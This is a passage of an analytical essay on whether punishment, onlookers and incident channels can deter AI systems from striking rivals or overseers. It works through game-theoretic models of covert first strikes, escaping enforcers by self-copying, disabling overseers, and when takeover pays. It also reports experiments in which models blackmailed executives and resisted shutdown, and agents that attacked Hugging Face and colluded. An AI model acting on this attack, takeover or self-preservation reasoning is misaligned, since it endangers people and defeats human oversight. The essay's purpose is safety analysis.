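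Chinese hacking of companies did decline. In *Red Line Drawn*, the security company FireEye (2016) studied 72 groups it suspected of operating from China and found that their known break-ins had fallen by roughly 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited public exposure of the hackers and Xi's reorganization of the military. It found that the remaining operations were more focused, so some of the apparent decline may have been better concealment.

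The effect did not last. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of violating the agreement, and prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers that December.

Penalties have done less to stop North Korea. In 2018 the US charged a North Korean programmer over the Sony attack, and in 2019 it imposed sanctions on the hacking group Lazarus. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The country was already under heavy sanctions, so new penalties could do it little further harm, and hacking brought in money that the sanctions denied it.

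The EU has also been slow to impose cyber sanctions. Its first, in July 2020, covered two attacks from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. In *Attribution: A Major Challenge for EU Cyber Sanctions* (2021), Bendiek and Schulze found that the EU's process for naming culprits was slow and depended heavily on intelligence from others.

We can't tell from these cases how many attacks the penalties prevented, because there is no record of the attacks that governments decided against. The 2015 agreement is the most encouraging example. The US made one narrow demand, threatened a specific penalty and timed it before a summit that Xi wanted to succeed. China could comply by giving orders to its own hackers. Country B could make a similar demand if Country A had ordered the attack on Borel, but if the attack was an accident, Country A would have to make its companies contain their systems better, and it may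 not know how. A penalty imposed three years later is also of little use against an AI system that may be preparing its next attack.

### The US-China incident channel

On September 25, 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced both a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed the two in almost the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

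Neither government has defined an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed notifications about incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026). Under that proposal, an attack on a private company like Borel might not qualify. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

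Suppose the channel worked, and Country A and Country B were the US and China. Some of Country B's questions would be easier to settle than others:

| Country B's question | What a message from Country A could contribute |
|---|---|
| Is the attack over? | Confirmation that Arden has shut the system down, which Country B can check against activity on Borel's network |
| Was it Arden's system? | Server addresses, stolen credentials and logs for Borel to compare with its own |
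| Did Country A order it? | A denial that Country B cannot verify |
| Who will pay for the damage? | An offer of compensation, if Country A chooses to make one |

Jiang suggests that a government could use a hotline to report that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, as a hostile civilization in Liu's novel would send friendly signals. Technical details would make the message more persuasive, because false ones might not match what the victim had found. Matching credentials and a shared storage account helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their investigations in July. A message could also persuade Country B to delay retaliation even if it did not fully believe the message, since waiting a day is safer once the attack has stopped.

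Governments can't report attacks they don't know about. OpenAI took a week to recognize its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and most of the 2026 incidents fell below the thresholds at which US state laws require developers to report. A government that sends a notification also shows that it knows about the attack, and that knowledge may trigger a duty to stop it. Lawyers might therefore advise a government to say nothing until it has investigated.

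The US and China have negotiated several agreements on crisis communications, but Beijing rarely uses the resulting links when a crisis erupts, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Two proposals try to avoid this through regular use. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope, informed by the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends routine exchanges so that the people running the channel already know how to use it in an emergency. Participation in that channel would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments.

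A channel of this kind could prevent a mistaken retaliation, but it would not punish anyone for a real attack. Under more ambitious plans, the two governments would agree on red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that is more than the next phase of talks can deliver. The White House has also set limits on dialogue. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). For now, a government in Country B's position would have to judge the other side's explanation and decide how to respond on its own.

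## Would onlookers act against an attacker that had not attacked them?

If Arden's system disabled Borel's, other companies and governments would see what had happened without having lost anything. These onlookers matter most when the victim can no longer respond and the attacker's own government approves of the attack. Whether they would act depends on what they stand to gain. The attacker may not know they exist.

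### Onlookers the attacker cannot see

Jebari and Asker argue that unseen neighbors should make the Hobbesian trap less dangerous. If a civilization finds another one nearby, civilizations are probably common, so many others probably exist unobserved. If so many live close together without destroying one another, something probably prevents them from attacking. Each side can then assume that the other is unlikely to strike.

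Jebari and Asker leave the mechanism open. It might be fear of third parties, or it might be that civilizations hide, which does not protect a civilization that others have already found.

The argument also requires that the neighbors have had time to attack. Suppose that without restraint, each AI system would have a 50% chance of being destroyed in any given year. A rival's survival for ten years would be strong evidence of restraint, because its chance of lasting that long without restraint would be about one in 1,000. Survival for a month would be weak evidence, because the chance of that would be 94% even without restraint. Most AI systems today are closer to the one-month case.

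Dam proves a more general result, which is less reassuring. He considers an agent that has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive for as many time steps as possible, and it can never be certain that it knows about everyone nearby. Suppose that one course is better than another if no unseen agent acts. It remains better under every possible belief about unseen agents only if the chance that one of them acts is at most

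**m / (m + a(n − 1))**

- m is the number of extra steps that the agent expects to survive by taking the better course, if no unseen agent acts.
- n is the number of steps after the first one.
- a is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks.

An unseen agent "acts" if it attacks or helps the agent, or strikes the rival. Such actions could make the other course turn out better by at most a(n − 1).

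Dam's main example is a rival that is known to attack in every later step. The agent survives a quiet step 90% of the time, its own strike destroys the rival 90% of the time, and the rival's attacks succeed 99% of the time. Over the first step and two later ones, the agent can expect to be present for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. So m is 0.722, a(n − 1) is 0.9, and the threshold is 0.722 / 1.622, or 0.445.

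The threshold comes from the worst case for striking. In that case, unseen agents destroy the rival immediately, then protect the agent if it held back and attack it if it struck. Holding back is then worth nearly 2.8 steps and striking 1.9. When this case has a probability of 0.445, the expected loss from striking (0.445 × 0.9) equals the expected gain from striking in the other cases (0.555 × 0.722).

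The threshold is below one half for every course, because m is always smaller than a(n − 1). In the example, it falls to 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred, mainly because an unseen protector has more time to help. If unseen agents never help, the threshold is still 0.474 over two hundred steps.

This undermines any confident case for striking first that considers only the rival, and equally any confident case for restraint. With a partner known to return cooperation, the threshold for collaborating is 0.459 over sixty later steps. Dam writes that his results "recommend no course".

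They also do not show that onlookers deter attacks. In the example, an onlooker that punished strikes but did nothing about the aggressor would have little effect on an agent's choice, because an agent that held back would almost certainly be destroyed anyway. On Dam's figures, holding back would be the better choice only if the chance of punishment were at least about 99%.

Unseen agents can make striking safer than doing nothing. In another of Dam's examples, striking reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which then attacks the agent. A much stronger enemy therefore expects less to be left to destroy and attacks someone else. The agent survives an expected 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

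An AI system therefore has no clear reason to hold back from attacking if it knows only that onlookers may exist. It would also need evidence that they punish attackers and leave peaceful systems alone.

### Fear of being next

An onlooker has the most obvious reason to act if it expects to be the next target. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker with two potential victims. After the first is attacked, the second has to judge whether the attacker is hostile only to the first or to both. If the second knew it was next, it would join the fight, and the first would resist because it could count on help, but if the second stays out, the first surrenders.

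Suppose an onlooker would lose 100 if the attacker conquered it. If it fights alongside the first victim, it loses 40 in the fighting and still has a 20% chance of being conquered, so its expected loss is 60. The onlooker should join only if it thinks its chance of being conquered would be above 60% if it stayed out.

If an attacker must give up more to make an attack, an onlooker may see less chance of being the next victim. An attacker that gives up a lot to attack one victim seems to have an unusual reason to want that victim. In a simple version of the model, the attacker's gain from each victim is between 0 and 1, and the chance that the onlooker is next is (1 − c) / (1 + c), where c is the amount the attacker gives up to make an attack.

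If the cost c is 0.2, that chance is 67%, so the onlooker would join and nobody attacks. If c rises to 0.4, the chance falls to 43% and the onlooker may stay out. When attackers can rely on the onlooker staying out, 84% of them attack. The victims could still resist together at this higher cost if everyone expected them to, so the outcome depends partly on expectations. But a penalty too small to deter an attacker by itself may make things worse by isolating the victim.

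A strike motivated by dark-forest reasoning should alarm onlookers more than most attacks. A system that destroys a rival merely because it might become dangerous has the same reason to destroy every other capable system. Che and colleagues find that attackers find it harder to divide their victims when the victims' fates are closely linked. The attacker would therefore want to claim a grievance specific to its victim, for example that Borel's system had been about to attack.

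The model also assumes that the first victim can hold out until help arrives. If Arden's system disabled Borel's within minutes, onlookers could still punish Arden, but they would have to do it without Borel's help.

### Reputation, free-riding and joining the winner

Punishing an attacker can also earn an onlooker trust. In experiments by Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016), people placed more trust in third parties who had paid to punish selfish behavior, and those third parties were in fact more trustworthy. A company that cut off an attacker at its own expense might attract customers in the same way. The prospect of earning trust gives onlookers a reason to retaliate only if others will see them do it.

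Each onlooker's main temptation is to let someone else stop the attacker, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that stopping the attacker is worth 50 to every onlooker, that one onlooker is enough to do it, and that anyone who acts loses L. A lone onlooker will act if L is below 50. When there are several, each may hold back in the hope that another will act. In the equilibrium where all N onlookers are equally likely to act, the chance that nobody acts is (L / 50) raised to the power N / (N − 1).

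| Number of onlookers | Chance that someone acts if it costs 10 | Chance that someone acts if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% |
| 10 | 83% | 22% |
| Very many | About 80% | About 20% |

More onlookers thus make punishment less likely here, whereas in Ou's model each additional ally of the victim lowers the attacker's payoff. Free-riding alone does not remove the threat of punishment when onlookers would lose little by punishing the attacker. It weakens the threat much more when the attacker is strong enough to make them lose a lot, or when several onlookers have to act together.

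Joining the attacker may be more attractive than fighting or waiting. In the earlier example, an onlooker that sees a 70% chance of being next expects to lose 70 by staying out and 60 by fighting, so it fights. If the attacker offers it a share of the victim's computing power worth 20, joining reduces its expected loss to 50, even if it believes none of the attacker's promises about the future.

Che and colleagues show that a believable non-aggression treaty between the attacker and the onlooker can make an attack on the first victim more likely, and sometimes an attack on the onlooker as well. They compare this to the German-Soviet pact of August 1939, under which the Soviet Union took eastern Poland. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

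### Punishment by a whole community

Onlookers that deal with an attacker regularly can punish it more easily by refusing to deal with it again. Suppose an AI system has twelve trading partners, each worth 1 a month to it, and values income in each month at 95% of the same income a month earlier. Its future trade with each partner is worth 19. If a strike would gain it 100, expecting to lose five partners (95) would not deter it, but expecting to lose six (114) would.

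Each partner also loses trade by cutting the attacker off. The standard solution in the theory of repeated games is to punish those who fail to punish, a kind of rule that the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm. If the twelve partners trade with one another on the same terms, a partner that keeps dealing with the attacker under this rule saves trade worth 19 but loses trade worth 209 with the other eleven.

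Merchants have used similar arrangements. The economic historian Avner Greif found that the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean refused to employ an overseas agent who had cheated any one of them. They told each other by letter which agents had cheated.

Community punishment needs a lot of shared information. Members have to know who attacked, who kept dealing with the attacker, and why a member has refused to trade, since members are required to refuse an attacker but may commit an offense by refusing anyone else. An onlooker usually has less evidence than the victim, so an attribution that convinces Borel may not convince its customers unless Borel publishes its logs.

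A central record can make it easier for onlookers to learn who has attacked others. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) showed how private judges could have sustained honest trade at medieval fairs. In their model, a merchant only had to ask the judge whether a new partner had an unpaid judgment against him. A public register of confirmed AI attacks could serve the same purpose if onlookers trusted whoever ran it.

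Michihiro Kandori (1992) proved that cooperation can sometimes survive without any shared record of who has cheated. Anyone who is cheated begins to cheat everyone else, and fear of this spreading keeps people honest. But a single mistake can start the same breakdown. Among AI systems that punished by attacking, the result would be a general war, so this kind of enforcement is much better suited to trade than to preventing first strikes.

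### Experiments with people

People often pay to punish someone who has not harmed them. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004), one person divided a sum of money with another who had no say, while an onlooker could pay to reduce the divider's earnings. Almost two-thirds of onlookers punished unequal divisions, and they punished the most unequal ones more heavily. Victims who could punish the divider imposed much heavier punishments than onlookers did.

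In these experiments the person being punished could not retaliate, but an AI system capable of a first strike could. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) allowed retaliation in a related game, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Targets retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperative members became less willing to punish, and the groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

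Behavior outside the laboratory also gives less reason to expect onlookers to act. Francesco Guala (2012) reviewed the anthropological evidence and found little sign that people in small societies make personal sacrifices to punish wrongdoers individually. They more often gossip, avoid the offender or act together, which requires less sacrifice from each person.

### Experiments with language models

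Language models can be even more willing than people to punish when punishment is a single, safe decision. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 AI agents, running four models, with 1,017 people. An onlooker saw one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

All four models punished more often than people did. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high. People punished less when punishing cost more and when the division was fairer. Cost affected the models less, and their punishment rate jumped when the division changed from 15:15 to 16:14. An onlooker that behaved this way might deter attacks, but it could also start a conflict over a trivial offense.

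The game removes most of an onlooker's reasons to stay out. The divider cannot retaliate, the onlooker has no doubt about what happened, and no other onlooker can punish the divider instead. Models behave differently in longer games that restore some of these reasons, but the punishers in those games belong to the affected group and so have a stake in the result.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a shared-fund game. In each round they could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models punished between 0 and 0.88 times. Llama-3.3-70B nevertheless matched human contributions almost exactly. Some models trained to reason at length did much worse, and o1-mini contributed little or nothing 69% of the time.

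The option to punish can also reduce cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested small open-weight models in groups of four. The option raises contributions among people, but it lowered the models' final contributions in four of the nine cases he could compare, by as much as 53% of what each agent had to give. Contributions fell most among the models that spent most on punishment and did not change for two models that never punished. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size.

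*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) used a market simulation to compare punishment with other ways of restraining cheats. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3, each told to care only about its own gains, traded for 200 rounds. The experimenters added programmed cheats after round 50, and there were 16 by the end. The table shows the average benefit to honest agents.

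| What the agents could use | Rounds 1–50, no programmed cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties with cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| A regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints, for a fee | 206 | 852 |
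| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

Agents that could pay to punish others did worst. Ng and Shen attribute this to free-riding, with each agent leaving others to pay. Free-riding cannot be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, these agents should have done about as well as those that could only communicate, yet they were far behind even before the cheats arrived. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so chance may account for part of the gap.

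Cutting ties worked much better, which fits the theory of community punishment. But hostile agents could exploit shared information. In a further test with the mediator, they cited real trades and invented motives for them. Honest agents could check that a trade had taken place, but not why. The hostile agents also flooded honest agents with tempting offers. In the first 50 rounds after the hostile agents appeared, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than with the simple programmed cheats. An AI attacker could similarly invent motives for its victim's real actions to persuade onlookers that the victim had been planning something.

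AI agents also seem reluctant to volunteer as punishers when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their simulated society should have. In 30 runs they proposed many penalties, but an overseer or the simulation itself would impose all of them. They never proposed that an agent accept a loss to punish another.

Even agents with metanorms, which are rules for punishing those who fail to punish, can end up punishing enforcers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents evolved such rules. When the experimenters prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and the agents punished anyone who tried to stop it.

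These studies used small models or models well behind those of late 2026, and the agents were playing for points. In Bin Tareaf's study, listing two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often a current AI system would punish an attacker, but better evidence that willingness to punish varies greatly between models and situations, so an attacker could not safely predict whether onlookers would respond.

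### States that were not attacked

Governments that the attack did not harm can still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts. It is less clear whether they can take countermeasures on Country B's behalf, a question the International Law Commission left open in 2001. Its articles let uninjured states demand an end to some breaches, mainly of duties owed to the international community as a whole. An attack on one private company would probably not qualify.

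Governments have since taken different positions. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states not directly injured could take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation. France rejected the idea the same year. Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to establish such a right. Small states have the most to gain from this right because they may be unable to retaliate effectively on their own.

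Alliances discourage members from staying out of a conflict by penalizing those that do. In Che and colleagues' model, when the attack cost is 0.4, the onlooker expects to lose 43 by staying out and 60 by fighting, so it stays out. If a defense treaty adds a penalty of more than 17 for abandoning an ally, through lost trust or other means, the onlooker will fight even if it isn't convinced that it will be attacked next.

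The best-known commitment of this kind is Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger it. But each member decides what help is necessary, and the attack on Borel would probably fall short of an armed attack.

Allies may punish an attacker even when the victim does not invoke NATO's Article 5. After a cyberattack disrupted Albanian government services in 2022, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, but did not invoke the article. The US, which had not been the target, imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. It had little to lose because it already had extensive sanctions on Iran. When the US and its allies blamed China in 2021 for the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers, they had much more to lose by punishing a major trading partner, and they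 did not announce sanctions.

Alliances can also leave outsiders more exposed. Che and colleagues show that an onlooker with reliable allies has less reason to defend the first victim, because it can rely on those allies if the attacker later turns on it. A large AI company that expected its government to protect it might therefore do little to defend a smaller rival abroad.

### Would rival AI systems take sides?

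*A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on the blog Continuations, argues that many superintelligent systems could be safer than one. A system would expect the others to oppose and perhaps destroy it if it tried to dominate, so it might keep its resources small enough to avoid attention.

This has the same weakness as MAIM, because the other systems may attack one that becomes powerful even if it has harmed nobody. To deter first strikes, onlookers must respond to attacks but tolerate powerful systems that have not attacked. The post also concedes that the systems might gang up on humanity.

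Similar systems may be more likely to collude than to police one another. None of the OpenAI agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face is known to have alerted the company, though they were the onlookers best placed to stop the attack. The agents shared a developer and helped each other with the same test, so they were closer to accomplices than to rivals.

Rival systems from other developers would have less in common with the attacker and more reason to fear it, but their ability to respond would depend on their own principals. A developer that trains its system never to attack other networks also trains it not to retaliate on behalf of a third party. A false flag could trick a system willing to retaliate this way into attacking an innocent target, and its developer might be liable for the damage.

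A well-behaved AI onlooker would therefore mostly stay out of the fight. It could refuse to trade with the attacker, preserve evidence and tell people what it had seen. It would give up little by doing these things, so it would be less tempted to leave them to others, and a mistaken report does less harm than mistaken retaliation. These responses would restrain an attacker only if the people who received the reports were willing and able to act.

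## When would these limits fail?

An AI system gains by striking first when the loss it expects to avoid, s · r · L, exceeds the punishment it expects, q · c · P. Punishment cannot deter a system that is indifferent to it. The system may also go unpunished if its developer or the developer's government welcomes the attack, and someone else may be punished if investigators make a mistake. Deterrence can fail even when the system fears punishment, the investigators are competent and everyone with authority over the system wants to stop it.

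| Failure | Effect on the inequality |
|---|---|
| A decisive strike leaves nobody able to respond | The right side is zero, however good attribution was |
| The attack is much faster than the response | P counts for less because it comes late, and c falls if the attacker escapes in the meantime |
| The system fears its own overseers | The left side includes a second threat, and an attack on the overseers also lowers c |
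| Enforcers depend on the same logs or networks | A single loss lowers q and c for all of them |

### Can a first strike be both complete and secret?

In the earlier example with r = 0.3, an expected punishment of 30 was enough to prevent a strike. A decisive strike brings no punishment, so even a rival with a 1% chance of attacking would be worth striking. Striking first would avoid an expected loss of 0.9 at no risk.

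Disabling every possible enforcer would be extremely difficult. A. Nobody concedes that wiping out humanity would take far more machinery and coordination than destroying another AI system. The attacker in the essay therefore attacks its rival first and relies on secrecy to protect itself from everyone else. It maps the rival's processors, network connections and backups, waits until it can reach all of them, and destroys them within seconds.

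It is hard for an attacker to find all of a rival's backups without being noticed. To be sure of finding them all, it has to enter the systems that hold them, and someone may notice each intrusion. Suppose the rival has 20 backups and inspecting each one carries a 5% chance of discovery. An attacker that inspects all 20 has only a 36% chance of going unnoticed. Inspecting only ten raises that chance to 60%, but the attacker then has to guess about the other ten.

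Backups not connected to any network are harder still to destroy, because they must be destroyed physically. According to A. Nobody, an attacker could use hacked industrial robots, drones, or people who do not know whom they are working for. Investigators might then see the damage without learning who caused it. But several accidents at one company's sites on the same day would look like an attack, and A. Nobody admits that researchers might notice a pattern if AI projects kept collapsing.

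Thorough preparation also takes time. In that time the rival keeps growing, and the attacker wanted to strike because it feared that growth.

These objections defeat the claim that a capable system could be certain of success, but an attacker doesn't need certainty. In the example with r = 0.3, it gains by striking if it can keep the chance of attribution below 54%. It may not need to destroy every copy of the rival either, if the rival would lose its lead while restoring from backups. Nobody expects the winner to suppress surviving copies over time, and a long campaign would leave more evidence than a single strike.

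Enforcers also have to act on what they notice, which OpenAI failed to do two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. A first strike could likewise succeed if people saw the preparations but did not recognize their importance.

### When is a penalty too late?

AI agents act much faster than the people who investigate them.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Claude performs several operations in the 2025 espionage campaign | One second |
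| OpenAI's staff must rule out a serious alert or pause the activity, under the rules adopted after July 2026 | 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents take about 17,600 actions while preparing and carrying out the Hugging Face attack | Five days |
| Hugging Face and OpenAI match the attack to its source | Nine days after the first break-in |
| A developer must report a critical safety incident to California | 15 days after discovery |
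| Outside researchers find the agents' messages on DSEWiki | About three months after the first posts |
| The EU imposes its first cyber sanctions | Three years after the attacks |

Delay by itself weakens a penalty only if the system gives less weight to later losses. Suppose each day of delay reduces a loss's weight by 1%. An expected punishment of 30 then counts as 27.4 if it arrives after nine days and 12 if it arrives after 90. If a strike would avoid an immediate loss of 27, the punishment no longer deters it when it is more than ten days away.

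But the danger from the rival may also be in the future. If the rival would not attack for 90 days, the avoided loss of 27 counts as only 11, and a penalty that arrives at the same time is still large enough to deter.

What the attacker can do during the delay may matter more than its patience. Suppose it has a 10% chance each day of escaping the enforcers, for example by copying itself to computers they don't control. The chance that they can still punish it after nine days is 39%. The expected punishment therefore falls from 30 to less than 12, even for a perfectly patient system.

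A late penalty therefore works best against an actor that can't disappear, such as a company or a government. It can also deter an AI system that has long-term goals and no way to escape. It does little against an agent that will stop running when its task ends, or one whose attack would disable the enforcers.

Enforcers could respond faster by automating their decisions, but they would make more mistakes. They can reduce the harm by automating only actions they can easily reverse. If an alarm is false, cutting an agent's network access for an hour does little damage, while deleting the model or attacking its developer could do a great deal.

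### When the system fears its overseers

An enforcer that can shut a system down is also a threat to it. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that its overseers will shut it down even if it behaves well, which would be a loss of 100. A strike with a 90% chance of disabling them would avoid an expected loss of 27. If the overseers are the only enforcers, they can punish the system only when the strike fails, so even a certain punishment of 100 adds an expected loss of only 10. Deterrence then depends on punishment by a government or another company that the strike would leave intact.

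*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, examines such conflicts using the bargaining theory of war. Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights, starts from the fact that war destroys resources. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 1, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both, so the theory has to explain why they would ever fight.

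One explanation is that each side has private information about its own strength and may bluff about it. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of 1 can give both that much.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AI systems. People can't work out an AI system's chance of winning a conflict from its benchmark scores, and there has been no earlier conflict of this kind to learn from. People may also be overconfident because they assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools.

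The other main explanation is that one side cannot trust the other to keep a bargain, especially when their relative power is changing. Suppose the resources are worth 1 in each of two years. People have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year, because the AI system is improving. War destroys 20% of the resources, and the winner keeps the rest in both years.

Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 to people. If they keep the peace, the most they can get this year is 1. Next year the AI system only has to offer them what they could expect from a war then, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to them, so they do better by attacking now. The AI system could promise a larger share next year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

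Goldstein notes that sudden jumps in power are especially dangerous, because two sides can sometimes renegotiate when power shifts gradually. Such jumps resemble the technological explosion in dark-forest reasoning. A court could solve the problem if it could hold both sides to their agreement, but human courts belong to one side.

Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI system, and its overseers could then demand more. They might promise to use the switch only if the system attacked someone, but the system would have to trust them to keep that promise. Goldstein thinks disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves would be just as hard to settle, because even limited improvement would shift power.

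Once a conflict begins, both sides may want to keep it limited but have no obvious place to stop. Human armies can use borders, or the difference between soldiers and civilians, as limits that both sides can recognize. AI systems may have neither territory nor civilians, and their data centers may be inside human cities.

Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and more trade between people and AI systems. But the analysis covers only systems about as powerful as people, with lasting goals that conflict with human ones. A much stronger system, such as one capable of a decisive strike, would lose little by fighting, so the argument that both sides prefer a bargain would no longer apply.

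### A model of shutdown and takeover

In a model published in January 2026, an AI system earns 1 in every period that it keeps running. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, assumes that its overseers have a fixed chance of permanently shutting it down in each period. The system can instead take over. This has a one-time cost, always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. Taking over pays if

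**C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))**

- C is the cost of taking over, measured in periods of normal operation.
- γ is the weight that the system gives to the next period relative to the current one.
- h is the chance of shutdown in each period.

The first fraction is the value of running forever after a takeover, and the second is the value of continuing under human control.

| γ | h | Value of continuing under human control | Value of taking over, before its cost | Highest cost at which takeover pays |
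|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

A more patient system gives more weight to penalties that come late, but it also places more value on permanently escaping shutdown.

Under the formula, indiscriminate shutdowns are also dangerous because they make takeover more attractive. For a system with γ = 0.99, raising h from 1% to 5% raises the highest cost at which takeover is worthwhile from 48.75 to 82.2. If the system is sure that nobody will shut it down while it behaves well, takeover is not worthwhile even at zero cost. Enforcers therefore deter best when they are strict with attackers and well-behaved systems can count on not being shut down.

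Saklakov then turns this into a game in which people also have a choice. The payoffs are mostly descriptions instead of numbers:

| | AI system cooperates | AI system fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | High for both | Very low for people; the AI system gets the value of taking over |
| **People shut it down first** | Moderate for people, zero for the AI system | Low for both |

There are two possible equilibria, mutual peace and mutual attack. Peace is possible if takeover would leave the AI system worse off. If the AI system would gain by taking over, people who know this will try to shut it down first, and the only equilibrium is mutual attack. If it would neither gain nor lose, peace is still an equilibrium by the usual definition, because neither side gains by attacking, although Saklakov rules out peace in this case too.

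These limits can make peace possible, but they do not guarantee it. A system that expects its overseers to shut it down gains nothing by cooperating, so it may fight even if the payoff is low. People who expect it to fight will shut it down. Each side would then be right to fear the other, as in the Hobbesian trap.

The assumption that takeover always succeeds favors conflict. If a failed attempt instead leads to shutdown, and takeover has no other downside, then with γ = 0.99 and h = 1% the system gains only if its chance of success is above 51%. At h = 5%, a 17% chance is enough. Outside enforcers could make success less likely, but frequent shutdowns of well-behaved systems would make an attempt worthwhile even with a low chance of success.

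Saklakov's model has one AI system and one human authority, so it does not show how a rival would change the decision. Its results for "almost all" goals also depend on assuming that the AI has no built-in aversion to harming people. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar objection to the broader argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. A system may have several goals, and if one is respect for people's preferences, it may outweigh the advantages of staying in operation.

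### Models facing replacement or shutdown

Experiments published in June 2025 suggested that some models would harm people to avoid replacement. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* placed 16 models in a fictional company where they could read and send email. In one scenario, an executive planned to replace the model that day, and the model could blackmail him. Nolan (2025) reported blackmail rates of up to 96%.

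The table shows how often five of the models chose blackmail. In the first case, the model had been told to pursue a goal that its replacement would oppose. In the second, it had no assigned goal, and its replacement had the same priorities.

| Model | Replacement with opposing goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
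| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |

The threat of replacement alone led several models to blackmail the executive, but GPT-4.1 did so only when its goal was also at stake. No model used blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

Tests of shutdown itself gave less consistent results. Thorstad describes work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

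Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. They also eliminated it by telling the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased the resistance if the models had been trying to survive. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behavior, and notes that the test involved a single task with no serious harm.

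The blackmail scenario has its own limitations. Anthropic designed it to leave the model with few options other than harm or failure, and revised it until two Claude models often behaved badly. It also put the important facts close together, as a story might. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said the situation was a test. The artificial setting may therefore have reduced the harmful behavior, although a model's stated belief may not drive its actions.

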